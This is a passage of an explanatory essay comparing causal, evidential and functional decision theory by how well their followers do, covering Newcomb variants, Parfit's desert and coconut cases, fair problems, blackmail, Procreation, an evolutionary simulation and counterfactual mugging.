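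In some problems, the ranking of acts is unstable. In *Death in Damascus*, a man must go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people very reliably, is waiting in the city where he expects the man to go. The more confident the man becomes that he will go to Damascus, the better Aleppo looks, so his estimate of each act's effects keeps changing as he deliberates. Theories are easier to compare, because nearly everyone dies whatever theory they follow, so the case favours none of them. Arif Ahmed's variant adds the option of paying $1 to decide by a coin toss that Death can't predict. Half of the people who pay survive and nearly all the others die, so a good theory recommends paying. It is less clear that the *act* of paying does any good, because going to Aleppo after a coin toss seems to have the same effects as going there without one, apart from the lost dollar.

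Greene adds that even if some problems have no resolution, that is no reason to ignore the results in problems that do. Similarly, he says, someone may need a special principle for choosing when the probabilities are unknown, but has no reason to use it when they are known.

This seems a good answer to the worry about viewpoints. An average can be relative to the agent's information and still be something we could, in principle, observe. But the method doesn't determine what to vary, and Greene himself says it is compatible with the aims of both CDT and EDT. He has a separate reason for varying theories. Bad luck, false beliefs and limited ability can all keep people from getting what they want, but he finds it odd to say that their rationality can too. If people don't differ in luck, belief or ability, those who do best ought to be the most rational. A causal theorist can reply that rationality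 is sometimes a hindrance, and Greene thinks causal theorists should say this instead of claiming that the predictor rewards irrationality.

### Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham

Three philosophers had already proposed to judge something larger than a single act, and Greene examines each of them.

David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), judged *dispositions*, settled tendencies to choose in a certain way. He counted a disposition as rational if and only if a person who has it can expect his choices to yield at least as much utility as the choices he would make with any other disposition. He later put the idea in terms of plans, holding that an agent should perform an act when the time comes if it is part of a plan that had the highest expected utility at some earlier time.

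Gauthier doesn't say which earlier time he means. This is a problem because the best plan to adopt before the forecast is to take one box, but the best plan to adopt after it is to take both.

Edward McClennen (1990) wanted rationality to be "a positive capacity, not a liability". His *resolute chooser* settles on the best plan and then keeps to it because she resolved to. The earlier time is then the moment she makes the resolution. But in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent first hears about the predictor when she is already facing the boxes. McClennen's theory has her take both, because she has made no resolution.

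Christopher Meacham (2010) replaced actual commitments with hypothetical ones. He started from the principle that if we expect the users of one theory to be generally richer than the users of another, we have some reason to favour the first theory. His *cohesive decision theory* has the agent follow the strategy she would have chosen for every decision problem at once, using her *initial credences*, the probabilities she would have had before any evidence:

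$$CoEU(CS) = \sum_i ic(w_i : CS)\,u(w_i)$$

Here *CS* is a comprehensive strategy, *ic* the initial credences, and each $w_i$ a complete way the world might be. The colon stands for whichever meaning of "if" the reader prefers.

Greene thinks a success-first theory should recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion case. Cohesive decision theory recommends smoking only if the colon has a causal meaning, but then it may not recommend taking one box. Someone without any evidence doesn't know the date, so she doesn't know whether the predictor has already made his forecast. Let *p* be her probability that he hasn't, and suppose his forecasts are nearly perfect. A strategy of taking one box then gains her about $999,000 with probability *p* and costs her $1,000 otherwise, so it is worth choosing only if *p* is above about 0.001. It is hard to see what would determine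 *p*. Its value also seems irrelevant, since people who take one box are richer whatever it is.

None of the three fully satisfies Greene. His own criterion is that a success-first theory succeeds when it has the best average payoff in appropriate resolutions.

### Several meanings of "gets more utility"

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT largely on the ground that its followers get more utility. The philosopher William MacAskill agrees with the spirit of this test but doubts that they apply it consistently. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, quotes them using at least six versions of it:

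- People who follow FDT get more utility than people who follow other theories.
- FDT gets more on average if someone faces the same problem repeatedly.
- Its followers get more "in expectation", with no indication of when we should take the expectation or with which probabilities.
- It tends to achieve more in practice.
- It does better in a limited class of "fair" problems.
- Its followers do well across possible worlds that include ones where they would have observed something different.

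An agent's actual result can easily differ from its performance across possible worlds. For example, an agent who finds an empty box in the visible version of Newcomb's problem and leaves with $1,000 has done badly in practice but very well across the possible worlds.

MacAskill thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares mostly mean the first version, understood as utility over a person's lifetime. He objects that this confuses a *criterion of rightness*, a standard that makes an act right or wrong, with a *decision procedure*, a method worth using. In chess, the criterion of winning is checkmate, but a good procedure includes rules that aren't part of that criterion, such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, a utilitarian who calculates the effects of everything he does may produce less happiness than one who keeps his promises without thinking about it. MacAskill treats CDT and EDT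 as criteria that apply directly to acts. If FDT is a procedure, it doesn't compete with them, and it is strange to compare the three.

MacAskill also doubts that FDT would win a contest between procedures. Real people can't calculate the expected utility of every option, so they do better with rough rules of thumb. Which procedure is best also depends on the facts. Yudkowsky and Soares say any parent would be glad to hear that a daughter follows FDT. MacAskill answers that if the predictors are long dead and he doesn't know what is in the boxes, he would hope she follows EDT or FDT. If he knows the contents and she doesn't, he would hope she follows CDT.

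Abram Demski, who defends FDT in a reply to MacAskill, answers some of this well by defining "more utility" as the average result of a policy, calculated with the probabilities that define the problem before the agent observes anything. The $990,010 in the table above is such an average. For rules of thumb, he suggests scoring the output that an agent's algorithm gives for particular inputs, which leaves out the resources needed to run the algorithm. Greene deals with the same point by separating an experiment that gives everyone unlimited time to think from one that sets a deadline, since we shouldn't expect the same winner in both.

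A theory can judge acts indirectly, by whether they conform to the best procedure, and this weakens the charge that FDT isn't a rival to CDT. MacAskill's own example is rule-consequentialism, the view that an act is right if it follows the set of rules with the best consequences, which is certainly a rival to judging each act by its own consequences. Greene explicitly states the counterpart for decision theory, that the rational act is the one recommended by the theory that does best in the resolution. So the two sides do disagree about the same act. But MacAskill is right that a good score for the procedure doesn't by itself show that the act is rational, so the defender of FDT needs a further premise to connect the two.

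MacAskill's alternative doesn't use that premise. In *global expected utility theory*, anything we can evaluate, such as an act, disposition, rule or character, is right if it has the highest expected utility among things of its kind. On the causal version, which he prefers, the right act when the boxes' contents are visible is to take both boxes, and the right disposition to have before the forecast is to leave the $1,000. These verdicts are consistent because one is about an act and the other is about a disposition.

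They also don't give the agent conflicting instructions at any one time. Before the forecast, she can try to become a person who leaves the $1,000, and the theory recommends that. After it, she can only take the money or leave it, and the theory recommends taking it. If her earlier effort succeeded, she will leave it, and MacAskill will say that she acted irrationally because of a rational disposition.

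### From a good disposition to a rational act

Gauthier wanted to rule out verdicts like that. He argued that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Derek Parfit disputed this inference for many years, although he had invented one of the best examples supporting it.

In *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984), a man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver and promises her a large reward if she takes him home, where he keeps his money. He can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He never does anything he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he knows he won't pay. The driver can tell he is lying, and she leaves him there for the night.

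He can't get home by deciding to pay, because he can't decide to do something he knows he won't do. To get home, he would have to be a different sort of person.

This has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with visible boxes. The ride home corresponds to the million, and the reward to the $1,000 that the agent must be willing to give up after seeing the million. The driver is the predictor, and she only needs to be able to read faces. Followers of CDT and EDT wouldn't pay once they were home, so the driver would leave them in the desert. She would take followers of FDT home because they would pay.

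Parfit discusses the case in terms of the *Self-interest Theory*, by which each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself. A person can change his own character, so under this theory the man should become trustworthy if he can. If he stays as he is and spends the night in the desert, he hasn't followed the theory. Parfit compares him to a patient who dies after refusing to follow his doctor's advice to move to a healthier climate. But Parfit doesn't conclude that paying is rational. If the man does become trustworthy and pays, the payment is still irrational under the theory.

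A disposition can be rational to acquire, and even to keep, when the acts it produces are irrational. In Parfit's example, a robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens the safe. Opening it is no safer, because the robber may then kill the whole family to avoid being identified. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has nothing to gain by staying. It was rational for the man to take the drug, and it would be irrational for him to end its effects early, even though what he does under its influence is crazy.

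Gauthier replied that the crazy behaviour was useful because it convinced the robber. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, therefore changes the story. The robber now sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does. The man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and this achieves nothing. On Gauthier's view, burning them would still be rational, because it comes from an advantageous disposition.

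#### When must the disposition be useful?

Parfit also asks *when* a disposition has to be good for someone if it is to make his act rational. He tries three answers on Gauthier's behalf:

- **(A)** He acquired it because he reasonably believed that it would make his life go better.
- **(B)** He still has reason to believe that acquiring it made his life go better.
- **(C)** He has reason to believe that having it is making his life go better now.

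To test them, Parfit imagines two people on a desert island, neither of whom can deceive the other. One tries to make the other his slave by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. The second islander makes himself into someone who ignores threats, reasonably expecting the threats to stop. But in a momentary lapse, the first demands a coconut and threatens to blow them both up if he doesn't get it.

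(A) implies that it is rational for the islander to refuse the coconut and die. Gauthier accepted (A) at first, then moved to (B), under which the islander may give up a disposition that has turned out badly. Parfit replies with a case in which the disposition once saved the islander's life. Acquiring it therefore made his life go better on the whole, so (B) still implies that it is rational for him to refuse and die, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach.

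(C) avoids this result, because the disposition is now about to kill him. But it also no longer supports the conclusion Gauthier wanted, that it is rational to keep agreements. Being trustworthy helps people while they are *making* an agreement, but by the time they have to keep it, the other side may already have done its part. The man from the desert no longer needs to be trustworthy once he is home, unless he is about to ask someone else for a favour. If he could lose the disposition just long enough to leave without paying, (C) would count that as rational.

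#### How much the counterexamples prove

The robbery case refutes the general principle that acting on a rational disposition is always rational. It is less effective against someone who scores policies. The drug makes the man resist threats, but it also makes him burn his manuscripts. A policy of resisting the threats and leaving the manuscripts alone would score higher, if the man could follow it, and the robber would still have no reason to stay. So a defender of FDT can agree that burning the manuscripts is irrational. The case of the man in the desert is different, because the driver takes him home only if she expects him to pay, and paying is the act in dispute.

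The islander is a harder case for that defender. The other man was supposed to foresee that the islander would refuse if threatened, and that expectation normally deters him from making the threat. If this deterrence works often enough, refusing every time is the best policy. In this case, refusing kills the islander, and he can see that it will. Parfit thinks refusing is obviously irrational, and many people will agree with him.

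According to Greene, Gauthier later moderated his view, holding that following a plan is rational only if the agent does better by following it than she would have done had she never committed to it. By this test, the man from the desert should pay, since he is better off at home without the reward money than stranded with it. The islander should hand over the coconut. An agent who sees the million should leave the $1,000, because without her commitment she would almost certainly have found an empty box. But someone who accepts this test won't carry out a failed threat if doing so would leave her worse off than if she had never made it. People who know this about her have no reason to take the threat seriously, and Greene counts that as a failure by the standard of success.

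### Should success come first?

Gauthier also argued more directly that the Self-interest Theory itself recommends switching to his theory of rationality, because people who accept his theory do better than people who accept the Self-interest Theory. Parfit credits Shelly Kagan with finding the flaw in this argument. The two theories are incompatible, so if the Self-interest Theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false. If the Self-interest Theory is false, its recommendation does not support Gauthier's theory. Parfit adds that the benefits of holding a belief are no evidence that it is true.

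Defenders of FDT make a similar argument that avoids Kagan's objection. Demski points out that if followers of CDT or EDT could choose a procedure for their later problems, they would often choose FDT over their own theory, while FDT's followers would keep FDT. He doesn't need CDT to be true to say this, because his complaint is that people who use a theory of good choice to choose a theory ought to end up keeping it.

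A follower of CDT who could rewrite her own decision procedure would not fully become a follower of FDT, because the rewrite can influence only later forecasts. She would leave the $1,000 behind if the predictor had examined her after the change, but take both boxes if he had examined her before it. Defenders of FDT find that boundary arbitrary, since the two predictors may be equally accurate and the boxes may look the same. Causal theorists disagree, because the boundary separates the forecasts she could affect from the ones she couldn't.

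Critics of the success-first view also deny that a theory is false just because it recommends deciding by some other method. Few philosophers reject utilitarianism because people who constantly calculate utilities produce less happiness. The critics give more weight to the principle that it is never rational to do something that will definitely make things worse. Someone who can already see the million and still leaves the $1,000 behind violates that principle. Defenders of FDT answer that a rule against making things worse is hard to justify if people who always obey it end up with less money.

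No theory can satisfy both demands in the visible-box problem. An agent who would never do what she can see is worse takes both boxes when she sees the million, but before the forecast she would have much preferred to be someone who doesn't. The critics mostly admit that they rank the two demands by intuition. The defenders ask what the causal theorist's choice is better at, if not getting people what they want. A causal theorist can answer that it gets this agent $1,000 more in her present situation.

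## Choosing the problems on which theories are compared

Suppose everyone agreed on which probabilities to use and whether to score acts or policies. They could then rank two theories on a single problem, but the ranking might be different on another problem. To call a theory better overall, we also have to choose a set of problems and decide how much weight to give each one.

### Why no theory is best on every problem

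The 2010 post *How can we compare decision theories?*, on the discussion site LessWrong, presents an argument that no decision theory could do best on every problem. The argument follows a pattern from game theory. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. When the same players meet for many rounds, no strategy is best against every opponent. Doing best against someone who always defects requires defecting in the first round, but that opening does worse than cooperating against someone who cooperates until the other player's first defection and then never cooperates again.

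The easiest way to build a similar trap for a decision theory is to offer a billion dollars to anyone who doesn't follow it. But that pays people for how they think, which looks like cheating. The post therefore gives a construction that uses only what people choose:

1. Take any two theories, A and B. If they really are different, there is some problem in which they recommend different acts. Call this the *base problem*.
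2. Now build a *follow-up problem*. The agent may take one of two envelopes, and the right-hand one holds $1,000. A predictor has simulated her in the base problem. He put $1,000,000 in the left-hand envelope if she did what B recommends there, and otherwise left it empty.
3. A follower of A gets $1,000 and a follower of B gets $1,000,000.
4. Exchange A and B in the predictor's instructions, and the follower of A gets the million.

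So each theory beats the other on some problems, and one can be better only for a certain class of problems. The post's author wasn't sure the reasoning was free of flaws, but the construction seems sound. It is an odd test, though, because the follower of A makes no mistake with the envelopes. She expects the left-hand one to be empty, takes the other, and could not have got more by any choice open to her.

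Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* gives an example called *Newcomb's Revenge*. The boxes look the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the opaque box contains the million only if the predictor found that the agent would take *both* boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, since nobody has a reason not to. If the predictor is never wrong, the winnings are as follows.

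| What the agent would do in Newcomb's problem | Winnings in Newcomb's problem | Winnings in Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Someone who expects to face one of these problems but doesn't know which should prefer to be a one-boxer only if the original is the more likely of the two (its probability must exceed 50.03%). Schwarz thinks neither problem is more far-fetched than the other, so without more information about the world we can't say which disposition pays better.

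#### Weighting by what people actually face

The obvious way to weight the problems is by how often people face each kind. This is enough to rule out silly theories. A commenter on *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* points out that the theory "always jump off the nearest cliff" wins in some narrow circumstances but won't win on average.

It is harder to use the frequency of problems to compare serious rival theories. A reader of Schwarz's post replied that people face something like Newcomb's problem all the time, whenever somebody decides how far to trust them by judging their character, while demons who take revenge on the trustworthy are rare. That seems right about trust. But Schwarz answered that the everyday cases resemble Newcomb's problem only if people care about nothing except money, pleasure or years in prison. Most people also care about their integrity and about the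 person who trusted them. For them, keeping a promise may be the act with the best consequences, and then CDT recommends it too. So how often Newcomb-like problems occur depends on what agents value as well as on the situations they face.

### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares try to avoid weighting the problems. They accept that no theory does best in every setting, and claim only that FDT appears to do best in *fair* problems. These are problems in which the agent has no false beliefs and the payoff "depends only on the agent's behavior in the dilemma at hand". If one theory did at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem, its average over those problems would be at least as high as theirs, whatever weights we chose.

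This condition excludes the follow-up problem and Newcomb's Revenge, because their payoffs depend on what people would do in a different problem. It also excludes problems that reward people for following a particular theory. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", on which people should pick the act that comes first alphabetically. A predictor could reward exactly the people who follow this theory, but nobody would think better of the theory as a result. The condition allows Newcomb's problem, because the predictor responds only to the choice she expects the agent to make in that problem.

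Schwarz sees no difference in fairness between Newcomb's problem and his Newcomb's Revenge, since in both the predictor gives a million to people with a certain disposition. But the problems differ if we are scoring policies for the problem at hand. A policy of taking one box in Newcomb's problem gets the million, whereas no policy for handling Newcomb's Revenge itself affects whether the box is full. A causal theorist who scores acts won't think this difference matters, because an agent standing in front of the boxes can't change their contents in either case.

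#### The missing definition

Fairness is still an informal notion. Yudkowsky and Soares say that there may be a theory that matches or beats all its rivals in fair problems "if a satisfactory notion of 'fairness' can be formalized", and they give an example of why this is difficult. Suppose someone keeps a copy of Fiona, who follows FDT, and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does.

Suppose, for example, that there are two identical buttons. Fiona's copy presses one of them in another room, and a player wins $100 by pressing the other. Fiona and her copy reason in the same way, so she always loses unless she can randomise. Carl, who follows CDT, may well win. The payoff depends only on which button the player presses, not on the player's theory, so the game is fair by the letter of the condition even though FDT loses.

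Yudkowsky and Soares respond that we should compare Fiona's result in this game with Carl's result in a game that punishes acting like Carl. That is sensible for games this simple, but they know of no principled, general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into the corresponding problem for another, and they aren't sure that there always is one. Until someone finds a way, the claim that FDT wins every fair problem can't be proved. Their evidence for it is that they tried and failed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

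#### What "depends on" means

Schwarz raises a more basic objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post that includes parts of his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He argues that the phrase "depends on the agent's behaviour" has more than one meaning, and that the rival theories differ on which one matters.

An evidential theorist can say that an outcome depends on an act if the act is evidence for it. In that sense, cancer depends on smoking in the smoking lesion case. In the version described earlier, people who abstain get −2 and people who smoke get −7. FDT's followers smoke, so they do worse in a problem that an evidential theorist can call fair.

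A causal theorist can say that an outcome depends on an act only if the act helps to cause it. The payoff in Newcomb's problem then depends partly on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent doesn't control, so the problem isn't fair. Taken literally, this standard would also exclude the bet on the ball, since nobody controls the ball's colour. To keep the bet, the causal theorist can borrow Wells's condition that people must have equal opportunities. The bet meets that condition but, on his view, Newcomb's problem doesn't.

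Schwarz grants that, on one reading, FDT's followers get more in the long run in many fair problems, though not in all. He thinks that this reading is tailored to FDT, and that no independent test of fairness makes FDT the winner. The notion of fairness still has some use, since everyone can agree to exclude a problem that awards a prize for following alphabetical decision theory. But there is no such agreement about Newcomb's problem, where we needed a way to decide between the theories.

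### The problems an agent comes to face

So far, followers of different theories have faced the same problems. In real life, the problems people face depend partly on how others expect them to behave. Schwarz therefore distinguishes two measures of success. A *within-problem score* compares how agents do once they are in a given situation. A *lifetime score* also takes into account which situations they get into.

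Blackmail shows the difference. Suppose a blackmailer learns people's secrets. Anyone who pays him loses 1, and anyone who refuses loses 10 because the secret comes out. He studies each person and approaches only those he expects to pay. He misjudges 5% of payers and 5% of refusers.

| | 1,000 people who would pay | 1,000 people who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Number he blackmails | 950 | 50 |
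| Loss for each person he blackmails | 1 | 10 |
| Total loss | 950 | 500 |
| **Average loss per person** | **0.95** | **0.5** |

Refusers have the better lifetime score, because the blackmailer usually leaves them alone. But each of the 50 refusers he approaches would save 9 by paying, so payers have the better within-problem score. FDT's followers refuse, while CDT's and EDT's followers pay, because the letter has already arrived and their choice can't affect that or be bad news about it.

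They refuse only if the blackmailer is good enough at his job. If he misjudges a fraction *e* of people, payers lose (1 − *e*) × 1 on average and refusers lose *e* × 10. Refusing is better when

$$10e < 1 - e$$

that is, when *e* is below 1/11, or about 9.1%. More generally, if paying costs *c* and refusing costs *L*, the break-even error rate is *c*/(*c* + *L*).

The details of his mistakes matter too. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, paying costs $1,000, refusing costs $1,000,000, and the blackmailer always approaches people who would pay. The break-even rate is then 0.1%. If he wrongly approaches 0.09% of refusers, they lose $900 on average, so Fiona refuses. At 0.11% they would lose $1,100, and she pays. (The paper has 0.011% here, which looks like a slip.)

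#### Is it crazy to refuse?

In Schwarz's more extreme example, the victim faces ruin and can escape it by paying $1, once, to a blackmailer he will never meet again. Schwarz says that of course the victim should pay. If he were known to refuse, he probably wouldn't have been blackmailed, but he has been, and he can't change that.

A commenter objected that Schwarz had misdescribed FDT, which does recommend paying when the demand is small enough. If ruin is as bad as losing $100,000, the formula gives a break-even error rate of 1 in 100,001, so FDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer is wrong less often than that. Schwarz replied, correctly, that his example needs only some blackmailer who is reliable enough. However, making the blackmailer more reliable also makes the bad case rarer. With these numbers, when FDT recommends refusing, at most one in 100,000 refusers ends up in Schwarz's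 situation.

The blogger Heighn, in *A reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, calls the within-problem score irrelevant because FDT's followers are never blackmailed. That is true only if the blackmailer never makes a mistake, and Schwarz specified that the blackmailer occasionally does. A better defence is that FDT's followers are blackmailed too rarely for the harm to outweigh the benefit of usually avoiding blackmail.

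#### The engineer's choice

Schwarz says the lifetime score would interest an engineer who wants to build an agent that gets as much utility as possible over its lifetime, which he agrees is a sensible goal. But he doubts that FDT would always be the best choice, because someone might give good options to followers of CDT and bad ones to followers of FDT. Heighn answers that someone could do this to the followers of any theory. That is true, so the possibility doesn't favour CDT, but the engineer would still have to find out which kind of world the agent was going into.

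An engineer could also leave the decision theory alone and change what the agent wants. For example, the engineer could give a follower of CDT enough pride that paying a blackmailer feels as bad as losing another 10. The agent then loses 11 by paying and 10 by refusing, so it refuses, and blackmailers who know this mostly keep away. Schwarz says that for a world like ours he would build a follower of CDT who cares about other people. Heighn complains that this changes the problem instead of solving it, and compares it to winning at chess by declaring the opening position a win. The complaint is fair as a point about ranking theories, because a comparison has to keep the agents' values fixed. But an engineer who wants successful agents is free to change their values, so looking for the most successful agent isn't quite the same as looking for the best decision theory.

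In the comments on his post, Schwarz says he prefers to compare theories by their results across a wide range of problems, *no matter how those problems came about*. He thinks selfish followers of CDT generally do better than selfish followers of FDT by this test, though he admits that he can't prove the test is the right one.

Comparing theories with every situation taken as given is a choice of weights. It treats payers and refusers as facing the blackmailer equally often, although in the example he approaches 950 payers and 50 refusers. CDT can hardly lose such a comparison, because it recommends whatever has the best effects from the given situation. The lifetime score favours refusing because it weights each situation by how often an agent of that kind gets into it.

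The commenter who objected that FDT pays small demands also suggested treating thought experiments as tests of a computer program. Each theory would be code that takes a problem and returns a strategy, and each problem would be code that takes a strategy and returns a score. A theory fails a test if some other strategy scores higher than the one it returns. The problems could then be contrived, since a theory that passed every test could be expected to do well in ordinary cases too. The commenter claimed that only FDT passes. Schwarz answered that somebody still has to decide what counts as passing, and that by his standard FDT fails all the tests in his post. Writing problems as code would at least force people to state details they often leave out, such as what a blackmailer does when he misjudges someone. But scoring whole strategies already assumes an answer to the dispute about what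 to score.

### Procreation

Schwarz thinks FDT can do badly even by the engineer's standard. In his case *Procreation*, a woman deciding whether to have children is sure that they would make her life miserable. She also has reason to believe her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. She would rather exist miserably than not exist.

If she follows FDT, she asks what would be true if FDT recommended having no children. Her father would then probably have had none, and she wouldn't exist. So FDT recommends having children, and she is miserable. A woman who follows CDT takes her own existence as settled, has no children, and is happy.

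In the blackmail case, an FDT follower gains because the blackmailer responds to her disposition. In Procreation, nothing responds to the daughter's disposition, because her father chose before she had any dispositions and never predicted hers. FDT counts his choice as depending on hers only because both come from the same decision function. An engineer designing the daughter would therefore gain nothing by giving her FDT.

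Heighn replies that the two women face different problems, because only one of them shares her father's theory. He proposes a revised case, *Procreation\**, in which the father follows whatever theory the daughter follows. A daughter who follows FDT is then miserable, but a daughter who follows CDT probably doesn't exist, which is worse. Heighn adds that an FDT follower whose father followed CDT would live happily without children. This can't be right if the father faced the same choice, since he would then probably have had no daughter of either kind. The possibilities are:

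| | Father follows FDT | Father follows CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter follows FDT | Alive and miserable | Probably never born |
| Daughter follows CDT | Alive and happy | Probably never born |

If two daughters have the same father, the one who follows CDT never does worse. But a family that follows FDT does better than a family that follows CDT. As in Newcomb's problem, the disagreement is over what to hold fixed when comparing people. Heighn's revision shows that someone choosing a theory for the whole family would benefit from FDT here, but it doesn't make the comparison neutral.

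The argument went on for several more rounds. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* insists that people who follow CDT in Schwarz's case are objectively better off, whether or not the case is unfair. Heighn answers that the woman is choosing whether to have children, and switching to CDT isn't one of her options.

Other readers doubted that the case is possible. They argued that her father had children although it made him miserable, presumably because his own existence depended on his father making the same choice, and so on back. An ancestor whose father had not faced that choice would have had no reason to have children. Schwarz replied that he had said only that the woman has reason to *believe* her father faced the same choice, and that CDT and EDT can both handle this without paradox. He was willing to be corrected about FDT but wanted to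 see someone apply it to the case, which is hard to do while FDT's main technical problem remains unsolved.

### An evolutionary test

Evolution is a natural setting for Heighn's comparison, because offspring inherit a theory from their parents. Noah Topper's *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) simulates evolution with FDT competing directly against other theories, and the code is public. Topper reports that FDT performs well on classical problems from game theory, and argues that its potential for superiority is robust. He left out EDT, so the main contest is between FDT and CDT.

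How a theory fares in a contest of this kind can depend heavily on what the agents know about each other. Suppose that they play the prisoner's dilemma, and that each player gets an imperfect signal of which theory the other follows. Cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives the other player 3. Half of the population follows FDT and cooperates with anyone who appears to follow FDT. The other half follows CDT and always defects. (The example is only an illustration, and its figures don't come from Topper's simulation.)

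| How often the signal is right | Average for FDT | Average for CDT |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.60 |

FDT's followers mostly cooperate with each other, and seldom with defectors, when the signal is accurate. As it gets less accurate, they cooperate with defectors more often and miss more chances to cooperate with each other. For these payoffs, CDT's followers do better whenever the signal's accuracy is 60% or less, whatever the mix of the population.

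The lower row also shows how evolutionary success, which depends on scoring higher than others, differs from the standard of doing best on average. If FDT's followers always defected, everybody would score 0. By cooperating, they score 0.40, but they would die out because their cooperation helps their rivals even more.

A victory for FDT in this game would be largely due to the set-up. When agents can tell who follows which theory, a theory that recommends cooperating with its own followers will do well if the signal is reliable enough. It also wouldn't show that FDT in particular was responsible, because EDT also recommends cooperating with someone who reasons as you do, and a contest without EDT can't distinguish between the two.

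The choice of games also matters. In a population that played both Newcomb's problem and Newcomb's Revenge, CDT's followers would collect the million in the second game, and the simulation's designer would have to decide how often they played it.

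## Averaging before or after the evidence is in

An average also depends on what the agent knows when she calculates it. In the bet on the ball, it made no difference whether she picked the best policy before touching the ball or the best act afterwards. The same is true of most decisions people face. But in some problems the best policy prescribes an act that looks worse than an alternative once the evidence is in, and then "best on average, given the information available" has two incompatible readings.

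### Why the two averages usually agree

Write $e$ for a piece of evidence and $\pi(e)$ for the act that a policy $\pi$ assigns to it. Suppose, as in the bet on the ball, that the agent's choice has no connection with the state. By the prior, the policy's expected utility is then

$$EU(\pi) = \sum_e P(e)\left[\sum_s P(s \mid e)\,u(\pi(e),s)\right]$$

The part in brackets is the expected utility of the prescribed act after updating on $e$. The policy's average is therefore the average of these expected utilities, each weighted by the probability of the corresponding evidence. For the policy of accepting only if the ball is smooth, the part in brackets is about 96.7 for a smooth ball and 0 for a rough one. The policy's average is 0.9 × 96.7 + 0.1 × 0, or 87, as in the earlier table.

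If the agent changes her plan for rough balls, only the term for rough balls changes. She can therefore maximise the whole sum by picking, for each piece of evidence, the act with the largest value in brackets. An agent who makes no plan and just updates on what she feels does the same calculation for that one texture. She leaves out $P(e)$, but this doesn't change how the acts rank, because $P(e)$ multiplies the value of every act by the same positive number.

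The result extends to a series of decisions if the agent has *perfect recall*, meaning she remembers everything she has learned and done. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, call a strategy *time consistent* if, at every point the agent reaches while following it, no other way of continuing has a higher expected utility. With perfect recall, a strategy is best beforehand if and only if it is time consistent.

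This is why nobody has to choose between the two readings when betting on balls or prescribing drugs. The good record of updating in ordinary life is also no evidence that we should average afterwards, because an agent who always followed the policy that was best by the prior would have the same record.

The derivation assumes that the term for each piece of evidence contains only the act chosen on that evidence. It can fail if the payoff in one branch depends on what the agent would do in another, or if she can receive the same evidence twice without knowing it.

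### The sandwich objection

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill objects that the standard ignores what one has learned, because it averages by the prior. Suppose he once thought he preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and found that he prefers hummus. He argues that avocado has the higher expected utility by the prior, yet he should obviously take the hummus.

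Suppose the prior probability that he prefers avocado is 0.6, the sandwich he prefers is worth 1, and the other is worth 0. He can follow any of four policies.

| Policy | Prefers avocado (0.6) | Prefers hummus (0.4) | Average by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take avocado | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Always take hummus | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Take whichever he turns out to like | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Take the other one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

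MacAskill compares only the first two rows. Demski replies that a decision is a function from states of information to acts, and that liking hummus and liking avocado are different states of information. The best policy, judged by the prior, is to take whichever sandwich he turns out to like. If he took avocado after finding that he likes hummus, he would lose 0.4 even by the prior.

Demski is right about this case. The prior determines how much each branch counts, but the policy can still respond to everything the agent learns. What MacAskill enjoys after one taste doesn't depend on what he would have eaten after another, so the agreement result applies and both ways of averaging favour the hummus. They can differ only when the outcome in one branch depends on what the agent would do in another.

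### Counterfactual mugging

In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a predictor who never lies tells an agent that he has just tossed a fair coin. It landed tails, so he is asking her for $100. If it had landed heads, he would have given her $10,000, but only if he had predicted that she would pay after tails. She will never meet him again, and nothing else depends on her answer.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
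|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse after tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The agent has only one choice to make, but it appears in the terms for both results of the toss:

$$EU(\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,u_{\text{heads}}(\pi(\text{tails})) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,u_{\text{tails}}(\pi(\text{tails}))$$

When she updates on tails, the heads term disappears, and she compares only a loss of $100 with no loss. She can no longer maximise the sum by considering each piece of evidence separately, because the act that is best in the tails term is worst in the heads term.

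CDT favours refusing because paying has no good effects. EDT does too, because the agent already knows that the coin landed tails, so paying can't be a sign of money to come. Yet, as LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out, followers of both theories would see the value of agreeing to pay if asked before the toss.

The predictor doesn't need to be very good. If he is right with probability *q*, whichever policy the agent has, then paying is better on average when

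$$\tfrac{1}{2}(10{,}000\,q) - \tfrac{1}{2}(100) > \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(10{,}000\,(1-q)\bigr)$$

that is, when *q* is above 50.5%.

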